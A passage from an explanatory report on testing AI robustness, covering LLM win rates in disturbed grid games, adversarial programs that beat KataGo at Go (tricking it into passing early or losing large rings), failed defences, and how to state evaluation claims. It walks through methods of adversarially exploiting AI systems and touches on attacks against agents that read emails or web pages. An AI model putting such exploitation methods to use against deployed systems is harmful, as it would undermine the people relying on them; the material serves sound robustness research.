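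| Model | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conclude that there is a large gap between ordinary task-solving and robustness. The low win rates are consistent with this, but they don't measure the gap. The table has no results for the same games without disturbances, so the models may just have been bad at the game.

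Some games may also have been impossible to win. The agent needs three keys, but the default layout contains only two loose keys and two rule tiles. With plenty of energy, the two rule tiles produce at least one key 75% of the time. Unless a hidden cell supplied the missing key, even a perfect agent would fail a quarter of the games.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also stress that the best model changed with the size of the grid. With 50 games and a win rate of 40%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro leads on the smallest grid by only one game, so the changes in rank could easily be due to chance.

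To separate the effects of the disturbances, the researchers switched them all off and then varied one at a time. Surprisingly, GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when it was moved to another place every ten steps, perhaps because the jumps helped it explore. But each setting had only five games, so a single win changes the win rate by 20 percentage points. These tests suggest ideas for larger experiments but can't establish which disturbances a model tolerates.

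The records of play are more informative. GPT-5 mini spent more of its early moves gathering information than the other leading models did, and its wins took the fewest steps on average on every grid size. Qwen3 used much of its energy early by trying out tiles, with little attempt to gather information first.

A better test would run every game with and without the disturbance and report both scores. Suppose one agent falls from 90% to 45% and another from 50% to 40%. The first agent is more fragile, since it loses half its score while the second loses a fifth, but the final scores alone would not show this. The first agent still scores slightly higher under the disturbance, so ranking agents only by the percentage lost would favor the weaker one.

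### How weak players beat the strongest Go programs

In these tests, nobody trained an opponent to defeat a particular model. Leading models broke even against an equilibrium player on 27 of the GENSTRAT games, but that doesn't show they are hard to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper also breaks even on average against the equilibrium strategy, yet it loses every round to an opponent who always plays scissors.

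The clearest evidence about opponents who look for weaknesses comes from the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat it.

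KataGo had learned by playing itself. Each attacking program instead played a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's neural network for its response to a position, but it had no access to the network's internals and had to follow the rules of Go. It trained first against early, weaker versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones as it improved.

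The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. When Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained another attacker against the corrected program, using about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The new attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

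More search helped KataGo only a little. At 4,096 "visits" per move, a measure of how much it searches, KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, but the attacker won 97.3% of games. When KataGo used ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a 97.3% win rate gives the attacker an average score of 0.946. Two perfect players who alternate colours would average zero, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least about 0.95, close to the maximum of 1 that a rock-paper-scissors player reaches by always playing paper.

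Yet the attacker is a poor Go player. It beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Single ratings can't represent this cycle, because they imply that a player who beats a stronger opponent will usually beat a weaker one too.

People could also exploit the weakness without special access. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

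### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions containing such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which processes the board in small local areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

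The table shows how often attackers won, with the number of visits the defending program used.

| Defence | Earlier attackers | Newly trained attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% (4,096 visits) |
| The same with more practice, May 2024 | – | 56% (65,536 visits) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | a few percent | 81% (512 visits), 42% (65,536 visits) |
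| Vision transformer | 2.5% (512 visits) | 78% (65,536 visits) |

Every defence held up well against earlier attackers but failed against new ones. Most of the new attackers still used rings, varying their size and shape in ways that people find easy to handle. One instead got KataGo to give away two stones that it then couldn't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 program at 512 visits.

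The defences made attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. But measured robustness also depends on the attacker. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, the attacker used against the December 2023 program won 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The May 2024 program had trained on more ring positions, yet it lost 56% of games at the same setting to a different attacker. Testing the newer program only with weaker attackers would have overstated its robustness.

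In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined the two types of network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. Starting from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original attacker beat the combined network 23.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a conventional one. This doesn't settle the question, because they didn't train a new attacker against the combined network, and the results of Tseng and colleagues suggest that testing with a new attacker is what matters.

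KataGo's creator, David Wu, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that the program now judges the vast majority of the problem positions correctly, but that nobody knows how to make neural networks reliable on them. He thinks KataGo relies on patterns that work for ordinary groups of stones but fail for rings, which are rare in its practice games. People usually understand the idea after a few examples, but KataGo seems to need examples of every variation, and there are too many to cover.

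*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) provides further evidence that equally strong agents can differ in robustness. Rubin compared ByteRL, the champion program in the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*, with an agent that searches before each move. The search agent won 50.5% of their games. But an attacker trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games, while one trained against the search agent won only 61.9%. Rubin trained one attacker per program and used different search settings in the two comparisons, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

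### Does the Go result apply elsewhere?

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but there are also reasons to expect other AI systems to be even more so. They chose KataGo because they thought it would be hard to exploit, and an attacker in Go can only place a stone or pass. An agent that reads emails or web pages gives an attacker many more options.

A stronger objection is that the weakness rarely mattered in practice. People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before. Someone who uses KataGo to review their own games may never see a ring. An average score against ordinary opponents is good evidence of reliability in that use, but poor evidence of it in a tournament with prize money or in an agent that handles refunds, where people have a reason to look for weaknesses and can share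 any they find.

### Stating a claim that the evidence supports

A well-supported claim names the ability, the family of environments, the budget, the harness and the changes that the evaluators tested. "GPT-6 Astra is a robust strategic player" names none of them. The GENSTRAT results support a narrower claim:

| Part of the claim | What the GENSTRAT results support |
|---|---|
| Ability | Choosing good moves from complete written rules, with little chance to learn about the opponent |
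| Family of environments | Generated two-player betting games with hidden cards |
| Budget | One deal at a time, with no practice |
| Harness | A rulebook, the events so far and a list of legal moves, with no memory of earlier deals |
| Changes tested | 50 different games, both seats, and three to five opposing models |

The full claim is that Astra, given the rules and a list of legal moves, won 0.72 chips more per game than the average of twelve models in single deals of newly generated betting games. In the games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve, 99.1% of Astra's scored decisions were best replies to equilibrium play.

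This does not cover repeated games, where an opponent could learn Astra's habits. Astra may have such habits, since Shadarevian and colleagues found that the strongest models almost always give the same answer in the same situation, while an equilibrium player would often vary its choice. They estimated that an opponent could gain only about 0.06 chips per deal by exploiting this predictability in the top models. But they assumed that the model's other moves follow the equilibrium, so an opponent who exploited several habits together might gain more.

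A company that wants Astra to negotiate with the same suppliers every month would therefore need two more tests. In one, Astra would negotiate repeatedly with the same opponents, using the company's own harness. In the other, a separate team or program would have time and a budget to find ways to beat Astra, and the results would include how much the attackers spent and how often they won.
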